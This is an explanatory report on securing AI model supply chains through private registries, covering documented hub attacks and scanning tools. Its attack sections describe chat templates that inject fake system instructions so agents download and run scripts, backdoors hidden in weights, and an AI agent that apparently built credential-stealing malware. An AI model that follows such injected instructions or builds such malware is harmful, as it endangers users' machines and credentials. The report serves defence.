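# Private Model Registries and Trusted Repositories for Sensitive AI Deployments

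## What a private model registry is

A private model registry is an access-controlled store from which an organisation's computers load AI models. It holds each model's files and records where they came from, which version they belong to and whether someone in the organisation has approved them for use. Organisations use one so that their servers do not have to download models from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish.

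The demand for private registries comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the trained model for others to run on their own machines. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face alone. A single line of code can download and run one, but it does not establish who made the model, whether anyone has tested it, or whether the same line will fetch the same files next month. An institution has to settle these questions when it decides whether to admit a model. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, defines admission as an institution's permission for an outside artifact to enter a defined use. The permission covers the model and the use together because a model that is acceptable on a researcher's test machine may be unacceptable in a production system.

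An imaginary hospital runs a 14 GB open-weight language model on its own servers to draft summaries of patient records. Its data team has also used patient notes to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how that particular base model behaves. The hospital has three concerns. A model from outside may contain either code that attacks the server or a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone may swap the approved model for another after the hospital has checked it. The adapter may also leak, possibly with traces of the notes it was trained on.

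### The parts of a model artifact

A model artifact is everything needed to load a model, and on a public hub it is usually a folder of files. Nearly all of its bulk is weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. At two bytes per number, the hospital's 14 GB comes to about 7 billion weights. The other files are small. A configuration file gives settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. A chat template arranges the turns of a conversation into the format used in training. Some artifacts also include Python code because their design is too new or unusual for the standard software library to build without it. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library reads the configuration, builds a model filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers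 with the trained weights.

Custom Python code is the most obvious risk, since it runs on the machine that loads the model, with the same privileges as any other local program. Hugging Face's library does not run it unless the user sets the option trust_remote_code, and *Auto Classes* advises doing so only for trusted repositories whose code the user has read. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in only 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%, and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope, another hub, but the study's example is DeepSeek-R1, a widely used reasoning model.

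Whether the weights file can run code depends on its format. Pickle, Python's general way of saving objects, lets a file carry instructions that run when the file opens. Hugging Face designed a newer format, safetensors, to remove that possibility. According to its documentation on docs.rs, a safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and then the numbers themselves. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the format as having no executable content. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external security review found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, though it did find some imprecision in the written specification. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of models in repositories with at least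 1,000 downloads a month still existed only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Chat templates are small programs, though they look like formatting. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains that they are written in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like syntax, and that Hugging Face's library saves them in a file beside the tokenizer. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a template runs on every request, before the user's text reaches the model. Proper sandboxing can keep the template from accessing the rest of the machine, but the template still controls what the model reads. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights and tokenizer settings, so someone inspecting the folder sees only one large binary file.

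Configuration files are the closest to plain data, but *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) shows that attackers can use even these to run unauthorised code. Its survey found thousands of suspicious repositories and configuration files.

A file that holds only numbers is therefore safer for the server that opens it, but not necessarily for the people who rely on the model's answers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes artifacts that people or machines write as explicit logic, such as scripts and templates, from artifacts produced by training. A reviewer can work out what a template will do by reading it, but nobody can do this with 7 billion weights, which limits what any registry can guarantee about the models it holds.

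### Four kinds of store

Model artifacts reach an organisation through stores that look alike to the software fetching the files. They differ in who controls the contents.

| Store | Who may publish | Who checks | Who can change a stored item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hub | Anyone with an account | The hub runs automatic scans; the rest falls to the user | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account |
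| Mirror | Nobody directly; it copies items from a hub on request | The operator, if it has set up scans | The hub's publisher until the mirror makes or refreshes its copy; the operator at any time |
| Private registry | Named staff and automated pipelines | The organisation's own reviewers | Staff with write access, and administrators |
| Externally curated trusted repository | The curator, and suppliers whom the curator accepts | The curator, by its own criteria | The curator |

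A mirror keeps a model available when the hub is down or the publisher deletes it, and it gives every internal server the same copy. Mirroring alone does not vet the models, and it can bring in thousands of them. Siddiq and colleagues recorded 3,863 new repositories with custom code on the hub OpenCSG in August 2024, up from four in July, and linked the jump to a new feature that copied repositories from other sites in bulk.

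Curated repositories are more familiar in ordinary software. Brandes gives the example of container images, the packaged programs that servers run. An arbitrary upload to the public site Docker Hub has a different standing from a Docker Official Image or one from a verified publisher. For models, a cloud provider or vendor can be the curator. The hospital would then have much less testing to do, but it would be relying on the curator's testing standards, which may have little to do with patient records. A private registry becomes a trusted repository only if its owner reviews what goes into it.

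Many organisations combine these stores, using a mirror to bring candidates in and a private registry to hold those that pass review. Brandes grades the routes by which artifacts enter an institution on a scale from 0 to 3. A direct download from the internet scores 0, while a mirror, a private registry and a curated catalogue all score 2. An institution scores 3 only if every artifact must enter through a governed route with scanning, approval and access logs. The scale is one researcher's proposal, argued from cases, but it reflects a common weakness. A registry does little to protect the hospital if the hospital's servers can still reach Hugging Face directly.

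### Digests, tags and signatures

A registry needs to identify its files, and a digest does so exactly. ORAS, a project that builds tools for container registries, defines a digest as a collision-resistant hash of the bytes. A hash function computes a short string from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same string, and changing one of the 7 billion weights in the hospital's model gives a completely different one. "Collision-resistant" means that nobody has a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. Anyone who knows the right digest can therefore check a copy from any source, including an untrusted one, by recomputing the hash.

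An artifact has several files, so registries commonly use a manifest, which lists the files and the digest of each. The manifest has its own digest, and that single string identifies the exact contents of the whole artifact, including the chat template.

Because 64-character digests are hard to remember, registries also offer tags, which are readable labels such as "v1.0" or "latest" that point to a digest. ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* stresses that the same tag can point to different digests over time. Public hubs have the same problem with branches. When a user requests a model from Hugging Face without naming a revision, the library uses the current contents of the "main" branch. A user can instead name a commit, which is one saved state of the repository, and Hugging Face recommends doing so for models with custom code.

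A digest shows that two copies are identical, but not that anyone approved them. An organisation can record approval with a signature, which a person or system computes from the manifest using a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can verify. If the hospital's reviewer signs the manifest of the approved model, a server with the public key can confirm both that the files are unchanged and that the holder of the reviewer's key endorsed them. The signature does not guarantee that the review was sound or prove how the weights were produced. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers cannot reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching digest gives no evidence that the training went as its documents describe.

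### One request through a registry

Suppose the hospital uses MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, and one of its servers starts up and needs the summary model. The server's settings contain the address `models:/note-summary@champion`. In MLflow's documented scheme, "note-summary" is the model's registered name and "champion" is an alias, a changeable label that works like a tag. The server sends the address with its credentials. The registry checks that the account may read the model and looks up the alias, which currently points to version 3. It then locates and returns that version's files. The server builds the model from the configuration, loads the weights and the adapter, and starts taking requests.

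A month later the data team finishes testing version 4 and moves the alias to it. The next time the server starts, the same address gives it version 4. Aliases are meant to allow this without anyone editing the server's settings. *Operationalizing Document AI* (2026) describes a production system that reads scanned documents, where engineers promote models through development, staging and production aliases in MLflow. They can also roll back to an earlier version when a new one fails.

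Whoever can move the alias chooses which version of the model the hospital runs. The server could request models:/note-summary/3 instead, which bypasses the alias. But a version number is still a label in the registry's database, and the files behind it can change unless the storage prevents overwriting. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that with badly set storage permissions or inadequate signing, an insider could alter a model's weights without detection. Brandes puts versions and digests on the same step of his scale for identity, which understates the difference between them. A server configured with the digest can recompute it from the files it receives and refuse them if the two don't match, a check that a version number doesn't allow.

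### What the record contains

A new member of the hospital's staff could not tell from the files alone whether version 3 is fit for use. That information belongs in the registry's record, which for this hypothetical hospital might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the hospital's base model |
|---|---|
| Name and version | note-summary, version 3 |
| Digest | SHA-256 of the manifest |
| Owner | A named member of the clinical data team |
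| Source | Hugging Face repository, commit identifier and date of download |
| Licence | The licence text as it stood at that commit |
| Contents | Safetensors weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template; no custom code |
| Test results | File scan, accuracy on sample summaries, name of the tester |
| Approval state | Approved for summarising notes, with the approver's name and the date |

The approval specifies a use because the tests covered only that use. If the emergency department later wants the same model to rank patients by urgency, the approval will not apply, even though the files and the digest will be the same. The adapter has its own record, which must also identify the base model it fits.

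Registry software supports some of these fields better than others. MLflow can link each version to the training run that produced it, which suits the adapter because the hospital trained it. Another company trained the base model, so the hospital has only the hub address and whatever the developer published about the training. Test results and approval usually go into free-form labels, such as validation_status:pending and validation_status:approved in MLflow's own examples. People can read such a label, but it becomes a control only when the organisation adds a rule, in the registry or in the deployment software, that refuses any version without it.

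### The main forms in use

MLflow is one of several machine-learning registries that grew out of tools for tracking experiments, and they are best at recording the history of models that an organisation trains itself. They are not always fully private. MLflow's documentation lists role-based access control, which gives each person rights according to their job, as a feature of managed services such as Databricks. A hospital that installs the open-source version needs to check who can write to it before treating it as a secure store.

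Companies already used general artifact managers for software packages, and the vendors have since added support for models. Cloudsmith's *A single point of control for ML models used across your organization* advertises a product that mirrors Hugging Face, stores private models alongside more than 30 other file types, and applies rules that automatically block, quarantine or approve a model.

Cloud catalogues build the registry into the platform where the models run. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* lists permissions, training history, versions and aliases among the catalogue's features. An administrator can use the permissions to give data scientists read-only access to production models, for example. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* describes a registry in which one version of every model must always have the alias "default", and commands that don't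 name a version use that one.

Some organisations keep models in the container registries that already hold their packaged programs. These registries follow the Open Container Initiative (OCI) standards, which give every item a manifest and a digest from the start. A specification called ModelPack defines how to arrange a model's files in that form. But someone has to repackage the model first, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) observes that most models never go through that step. Serving software commonly fetches them from a cloud storage folder or directly from Hugging Face, using an address that is not tied to the files' content.

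## Attacks that reach deployments through public model hubs

An attacker can reach servers that load models straight from Hugging Face by publishing a malicious model that people mistake for a legitimate one, or by taking over the name of a model already in use. Neither method requires breaking into the hub, and the attacks that security researchers documented in 2025 and 2026 needed only ordinary user accounts. Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, but the company saw no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

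### A counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A hospital might use it to strip names from patient notes. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a counterfeit on Hugging Face called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, adding only an instruction to run start.bat on Windows or a script called loader.py on other systems.

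The script first printed fake training output to pass for a real loader. A function whose name suggested an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. That command downloaded a second program, which asked for administrator rights, set Microsoft Defender to ignore the files it was about to add, and launched an infostealer. This malware took saved passwords and session cookies from browsers, along with cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows, and the script failed silently on Linux and macOS. Because the command was on an outside site, the attackers could replace it at any time without changing the repository, and a scan of the repository could examine the script but not the malware.

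The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name and surname followed by digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script. A reviewer who judged quality by the download count would have relied on a number that the attackers could buy or fake. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that had nearly the same script, had been online since 24 April, and borrowed the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that Hugging Face has disabled access to the counterfeit.

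This attack depended on a person running a script by hand. A server that loaded the model through Hugging Face's library would not ordinarily have run loader.py. At the imaginary hospital, the machine most at risk would be an analyst's Windows laptop, which might hold the passwords to the hospital's own registry.

### Models that steal credentials from servers

An attack from November 2026 targeted the servers themselves. JFrog, a company that sells artifact managers and studies attacks on software, found a new Hugging Face account offering a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The model contained a credential stealer instead of trained weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

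The attacker had put the malicious code in several parts of the artifact. The configuration file pointed to custom Python code that would run before any weights loaded if the user had set trust_remote_code. Two pickle files held the same code. The chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox. Recent software blocks some of these routes by default. PyTorch blocks the pickle instructions from version 2.6, and Hugging Face's library runs templates in a sandbox, but some inference servers run them without one.

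Once running, the code read the server's environment variables, which are settings passed to programs at start-up that often include passwords and access keys. It also looked for the token that identifies a program to Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using the hub's normal upload feature. A firewall that lets the hospital's servers contact Hugging Face for downloads would also allow this upload, unless it distinguishes downloads from uploads.

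JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run sent its API key and database password to the hub, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, which had no weights and carried no warning from Hugging Face. This version searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looked like one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is evidence of what attackers are trying to do and how easily they can try again.

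*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports a cruder attack, in which a supposed language model consisted of a single 10.2 KB pickle file. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine. Users had downloaded it 108 times in three days, although a real language model is many thousands of times larger. The same researcher's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) describes a malicious repository named test-lora-weights, after LoRA, a popular method of making adapters. Both reports rest on one person's analysis, but the second is a reason to treat adapters, like full models, as untrusted downloads.

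### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A malicious template can also do harm without escaping its sandbox, as Pillar Security (2025) described for GGUF files. An attacker adds instructions to the template that take effect only when a user's request contains certain words. Hugging Face's web page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained the malicious one. Pillar Security reported this to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, in June 2025. According to Pillar Security, the platforms did not consider it a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet the models they download.

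In November 2026 the security research group malspark found attackers using the method. It scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored", meaning that they answer requests the original models refuse.

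One account, Mir2k, attached a Windows program to the end of two model files, after the last block of weights, where software that loads GGUF files does not read. The models worked normally and at first had clean templates. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running typed commands. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, the command found the largest GGUF file in the user's folders, extracted the hidden program from the end and ran it. The program could record keystrokes, steal browser passwords, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

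The other account, timdedid, targeted people who let AI agents run commands for them. Its three models had no hidden program. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. An agent with permission to use PowerShell could follow that instruction without the user pasting anything. malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

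The headline of malspark's post gives the number of victims as more than 2,400, but this is based on 2,428 downloads. Loading the files did not infect anyone, and copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November lacked the template that triggered the attack. Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, when downloads stood at 2,807, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026).

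The change of template matters most for registries. A reviewer who tested a Mir2k model on 25 November would have found a working model with an ordinary template, but a server that fetched it again by name on 27 November would have received the version with the malicious template. The hidden program was already in the files, but Mir2k had compressed it in one of the two so that scanners would not recognise it as a Windows program. malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, searches for both suspicious templates and extra bytes at the end of a file, and can rebuild the file with the same weights and nothing after them. An organisation can also start the model with a separate template that its own staff have read. Switching to safetensors would solve only half the problem. 黃 reports that, according to analysts at Spectrum Security, the format does not allow extra data at the end, but a safetensors model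 still needs a chat template.

### When a model's name changes hands

Public hubs identify a model by its publisher's account name followed by the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, showed that an outsider could take over such a name without stealing a password.

Suppose the imaginary hospital's base model comes from a small developer and its address on Hugging Face is ClinicModels/notes-7b. The developer deletes the ClinicModels account, and Hugging Face then lets anyone register the name. An attacker registers it, creates a new repository called notes-7b and uploads a malicious model. The next time a hospital server requests ClinicModels/notes-7b, it receives the attacker's files, even though the hospital hasn't changed its settings.

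In this version, requests for the model fail with a "not found" error between the deletion and the attacker's upload, which may prompt someone to investigate. These errors don't occur if a larger company first buys the developer and moves the model to its own account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one to keep existing software working. If the developer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and the hospital's servers switch from the original model to the malicious one.

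Saraf and Balassiano tested this against two large commercial catalogues. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models in a few steps and puts a green tick on those Google has verified as deployable. The researchers found several verified models whose publishers no longer had Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, a dedicated environment with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. They repeated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service through which a customer's programs reach the model. This gave them a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

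Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no comparable fix at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained. A daily scan also leaves up to a day in which an attacker could register the missing publisher's name and wait for someone to deploy the model.

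Google had verified that each model on the Vertex AI list could run on its platform, but the content came from Hugging Face under a name that Google did not control. Customers still had reason to think that Google vouched for the models. Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and Saraf and Balassiano found several there that were open to the same takeover. A catalogue can pass on its source's weakness to people who never visit the source, as could the hospital's own mirror if it refreshed its copies by name.

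Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could register. Some of the names were default settings, which a user might never see. Checkmarx, another security company, found a related problem with "checkpoints", a common name for the folder where developers save trained models. A local path such as checkpoints/my-model looks the same as a request for a model by a publisher called "checkpoints", so if the folder is missing, the software may try the hub instead. The username was unclaimed, and Checkmarx registered it to keep it from attackers.

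For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying a model, then copying it into storage the organisation controls. They also advise naming an exact commit whenever software still loads from the hub, and searching source code for references to abandoned names.

### How common malicious models are

malspark's result works out at about one malicious repository in 655,000. Protect AI, a security company whose scan results appear on Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models. By then its database held 4 million scans covering 1.4 million repositories, as Nguyen, Le and Babar note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). If each model is one repository, Protect AI had flagged nearly 4% of them, a rate more than 20,000 times as high as malspark's.

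Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. malspark looked for attacks in GGUF files and reported only the models it judged malicious. Protect AI counted issues across several file formats, with an average of about seven per flagged model, and an issue can be an unintentional weakness. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database flags it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. That is a good reason to convert the file to a safer format, but it does not mean the publisher intended an attack.

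Both figures have other limits. Many repositories have no chat template, so a fairer base for malspark's five might be the 572,184 templates it examined, which gives one in about 114,000. Its scan was also a snapshot, taken on 26 November, two days after Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories from the JFrog case. Broader counts can include harmless demonstrations. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) cites JFrog's observation that researchers upload some of the suspicious files to prove that an attack is possible or to earn a reward. The same article describes two models with working reverse shells that had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, so a low count may also reflect poor detection.

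JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting demonstrations, that led visitors towards password-stealing malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026). These pages would dominate any count of malicious content on the site, but no server would have loaded them as models.

The hospital can't tell from these numbers how likely its next download is to be malicious, because that depends heavily on where it gets the model. An official release from an established developer carries a different risk from an "uncensored" copy published by an account opened the same month.

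### How flagged models spread

A flagged model can do harm only if someone loads it, so Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with more than 21,000 mentions across over 5,000 repositories. The 16,977 models are only about a third of Protect AI's earlier total, perhaps in part because the earlier count included findings that were merely suspicious.

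The researchers also found that the flagged models had been reused in 419 fine-tuned derivatives (models made by training a flagged model further), 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face Spaces. The sentiment model alone appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces and had 24 derivatives, some of which inherited its unsafe file format. Five repositories included the model in container images meant for production.

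The team analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, to see how developers handled these models. It looked for recurring patterns in how programs passed a model's name to the function that loaded it. None of the patterns included checking where the model came from or making it safe. Developers often relied on the loading software's default settings, and some turned off its protections.

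The study shows how a model can get past a list of forbidden names. If the hospital blocks the sentiment model, it could still admit a derivative with a different name, or a container image that already includes the model. The results do not show that anyone was harmed. A model's name in a source file does not prove that the program ran or that the flagged weakness was exploitable, and public code on GitHub may differ from what hospitals and banks run internally.

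### Registry controls aimed at each attack

| Attack | What the attacker relies on | Registry control aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit release, such as the fake Privacy Filter | Staff who trust a familiar name and a high download count | A reviewer confirms the publisher's account before admission, and staff load models only from the private registry |
| Custom code that steals credentials | A server that loads the model with trust_remote_code switched on | Admission rules refuse custom code or require someone to read it |
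| Malicious pickle file | Software that follows instructions in the file on opening it | File scans, and a rule that admits only formats such as safetensors |
| Poisoned chat template | Users and agents who act on the model's output | Template review at admission, or a template that the organisation supplies |
| Program hidden after the weights | Loading software that ignores the end of the file | A check for extra bytes, or a rebuilt file without them |
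| Malicious update after review | Servers that fetch the current version by name | A stored copy that servers request by digest |
| Reuse of an abandoned name | Catalogues and programs that identify a model by name alone | An internal copy, with the source commit and digest on record |
| Upload of stolen credentials to the hub | Servers with an open connection to the hub | Network rules that let servers reach only the private registry |
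| Flagged model inside a derivative or container image | Reviewers who check only the outer name | A provenance record that identifies the base model and every packaged component |

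## How outside models are checked before admission

The imaginary hospital can combine most of these controls into one procedure. When a staff member asks for a model, reviewers download it into quarantine, scan its files, convert the weights to a format that cannot run code, test how the model behaves, and then either reject it or approve a copy for the private registry. Tools for finding malicious code in model files improved considerably in 2026, but nobody has an equally reliable way to find a backdoor in the weights.

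### Request and quarantine

A useful request specifies the publisher's account, the model, the commit and the intended use. If a doctor asks only for "the Qwen model", the reviewer has to choose between the original and many copies, any of which might be counterfeit. When the request gives the exact account, the reviewer can check that it matches the one linked from the developer's website.

An isolated computer then downloads the files. It can reach the hub but not the rest of the hospital's network, and it has no patient records, passwords or access keys for malicious code to steal. The reviewer computes a digest for every file on arrival and runs all further checks on that copy. If the publisher changes the repository during the review, the hospital still knows which files it tested.

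Reviewers can also discard files that the hospital does not need. Many repositories offer the same weights as both pickle and safetensors, often because older software still expects the pickle version. *PickleBall* counted 1.7 billion downloads a month from such repositories. It also found fine-tuned versions of recent language models, including Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, with an extra pickle file of training settings. A server that only generates text needs neither the duplicate weights nor the training settings.

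### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file can run code because it is a small program for rebuilding saved objects. Python runs it on an interpreter called the Pickle Machine. Most instructions create values such as numbers and lists, but some import a named Python function and call it with arguments from the file. A legitimate model file might call a function that turns stored bytes into a block of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and the command will run while the model is loading.

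A safetensors file cannot specify a function for the loader to call. The loader could still contain a bug, but an attacker would have to find and exploit it, whereas pickle runs code by design.

Weights-only loading keeps the pickle format but restricts which functions a file can use. PyTorch's loader permits a short list of functions and stops with an error if a file uses any other. The list suits models saved with PyTorch alone, but other libraries often store additional objects. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model would not load with weights-only loading. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

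Someone who needs one of these models can add functions to the list, but has to judge alone whether each is safe. Some libraries switch the protection off instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this so that its own models will load. The hospital therefore can't rely on PyTorch's safe default without checking whether the library that calls PyTorch has overridden it.

### A separate list for each library

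The study's tool, PickleBall, replaces PyTorch's general list with one made for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of the type of model that the file should contain. It then works through all the model's nested parts and collects the functions that Python needs to rebuild them. This produces a list of functions that a file may import and a much shorter list of those it may call. For Flair, the tool permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls.

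A modified loader enforces both lists. When a file imports something outside them, the loader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training records that are not used for predictions, and the dummy objects let these models load safely.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, two of which they had built themselves. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%). PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 benign models (62.3%). Most of the benign models PickleBall failed to load came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. It loaded only 19 of the 63 YOLO models but 182 of the other 189, so the share of benign models it loads will depend heavily on which libraries an organisation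 uses.

PickleBall does not prevent an attacker from combining permitted functions in a harmful way. The researchers knew of no attack that did this, but they left open whether one was possible.

### How well scanners find malicious files

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it and reports anything suspicious. Most scanners look for the names of risky functions, which causes false alarms because those functions also have harmless uses. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can misuse it, but ordinary YOLO models also need it. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) inspected 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found them all harmless.

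The DITTO scanner examines how a file would use each function. It lets the normal loading software find the pickle instructions, then intercepts them and simulates the harmless ones. For each risky step, it records the function and its arguments without running the function. It then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether they look like part of rebuilding a model or like an attack. For one malicious model from Hugging Face, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file passing the attacker's code to a function that would run it.

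On a benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, DITTO found every malicious model and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones (0.7%). It took about four seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for older scanners. DITTO missed no malicious models with its default language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but missed 24 of the 92 with GPT-4.1-nano. The missed files were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage, such as ones that ran a command to print a message. An organisation that changes the language model should therefore repeat the benchmark before trusting the scanner. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model, and Qin and colleagues have run only preliminary tests of DITTO's resistance to this.

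Another approach is to load the model in isolation and watch what it does to the computer. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MOAT that does this. Models made with the same software framework interact with the operating system in similar ways, and MOAT relies on this similarity. For example, loading a PyTorch model from a local file requires reading the file and reserving memory, but not contacting a remote server. The researchers recorded about 1,600 models in normal use and checked the observed actions by hand. They then listed between 4 and 21 permitted types of action for each combination of framework and stage of use, such as loading or inference, and MOAT reports any action outside the list.

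MOAT detects attacks by their effects, so it also works on formats other than pickle and can find attacks that begin only after loading. It detected all 31 attacks in one set of tests, including four that used a vulnerability not yet public. The researchers then used it to load 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. The researchers inspected only the flagged files, so the number of malicious files MOAT missed is unknown.

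Digregorio and colleagues also tested MOAT on 334 of the models from the PickleBall study. They counted a model as malicious only if it could harm the computer, and by that definition MOAT made no mistakes. Under the original labels, it missed 21 of 80 malicious models (26.2%). Of those 21, 18 did little more than run code to print a message. A hospital would probably want to reject such models anyway, since their next version could just as easily run harmful code.

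| Check | Test set | Malicious models missed | Benign models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | *PickleBall* | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | *PickleBall* | 47.6% | 0% |
| Weights-only loading | *PickleBall* | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | *PickleBall* | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | *DITTO* | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | *DITTO* | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | *DITTO* | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | *DITTO* | 0% | 0.7% |
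| MOAT | *PickleBall*, relabelled | 0% | 0% |
| MOAT | *PickleBall*, original labels | 26.2% | 0% |

Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan. Fickling has a very high false-alarm rate because its list of permitted functions covers only a few of those built into Python. The rates on the *DITTO* benchmark exclude files that a scanner could not process, and ModelScan could process only 79.3% of the files. The hospital should treat any file that a scanner cannot process as having failed the scan. The test sets overlap because Qin and colleagues reused the PickleBall models. Qin's team and Digregorio's team both concluded that one of the 84 supposedly malicious models was harmless.

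Even low false-alarm rates produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. MOAT's 23 detections amount to about one malicious file in 3,400. If the hospital scanned files with the same proportion of attacks, DITTO would raise roughly 24 false alarms for every malicious file it caught, and PickleScan nearly 1,000. A hospital that admits a few dozen models a year can investigate each alarm by hand, but the operators of a mirror that brings in thousands probably can't.

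### Conversion, testing and approval

If a model passes the scan but is available only as a pickle file, a reviewer can load it once on the quarantined computer and save the weights as safetensors. The reviewer should use weights-only loading where possible and wipe the computer afterwards, since loading the file may have run code. Qin and colleagues found pickle models in only 9.3% of popular repositories from the year to June 2026, so most new candidates will not need this step.

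Conversion changes the file's bytes and therefore its digest. The hospital should record both digests and confirm that every block of numbers is the same in both versions. A faithful conversion removes any instructions stored with the weights but leaves the weights unchanged, including any backdoor they contain.

The reviewer then tests the converted model with the configuration and chat template that the hospital will use. Invented patient notes are safer than real ones at this stage. The tests should check whether summaries leave out allergies, invent diagnoses, or contain links and commands that are not in the notes. Some of the notes should contain misleading instructions, since a real record may include text copied from an email or a website.

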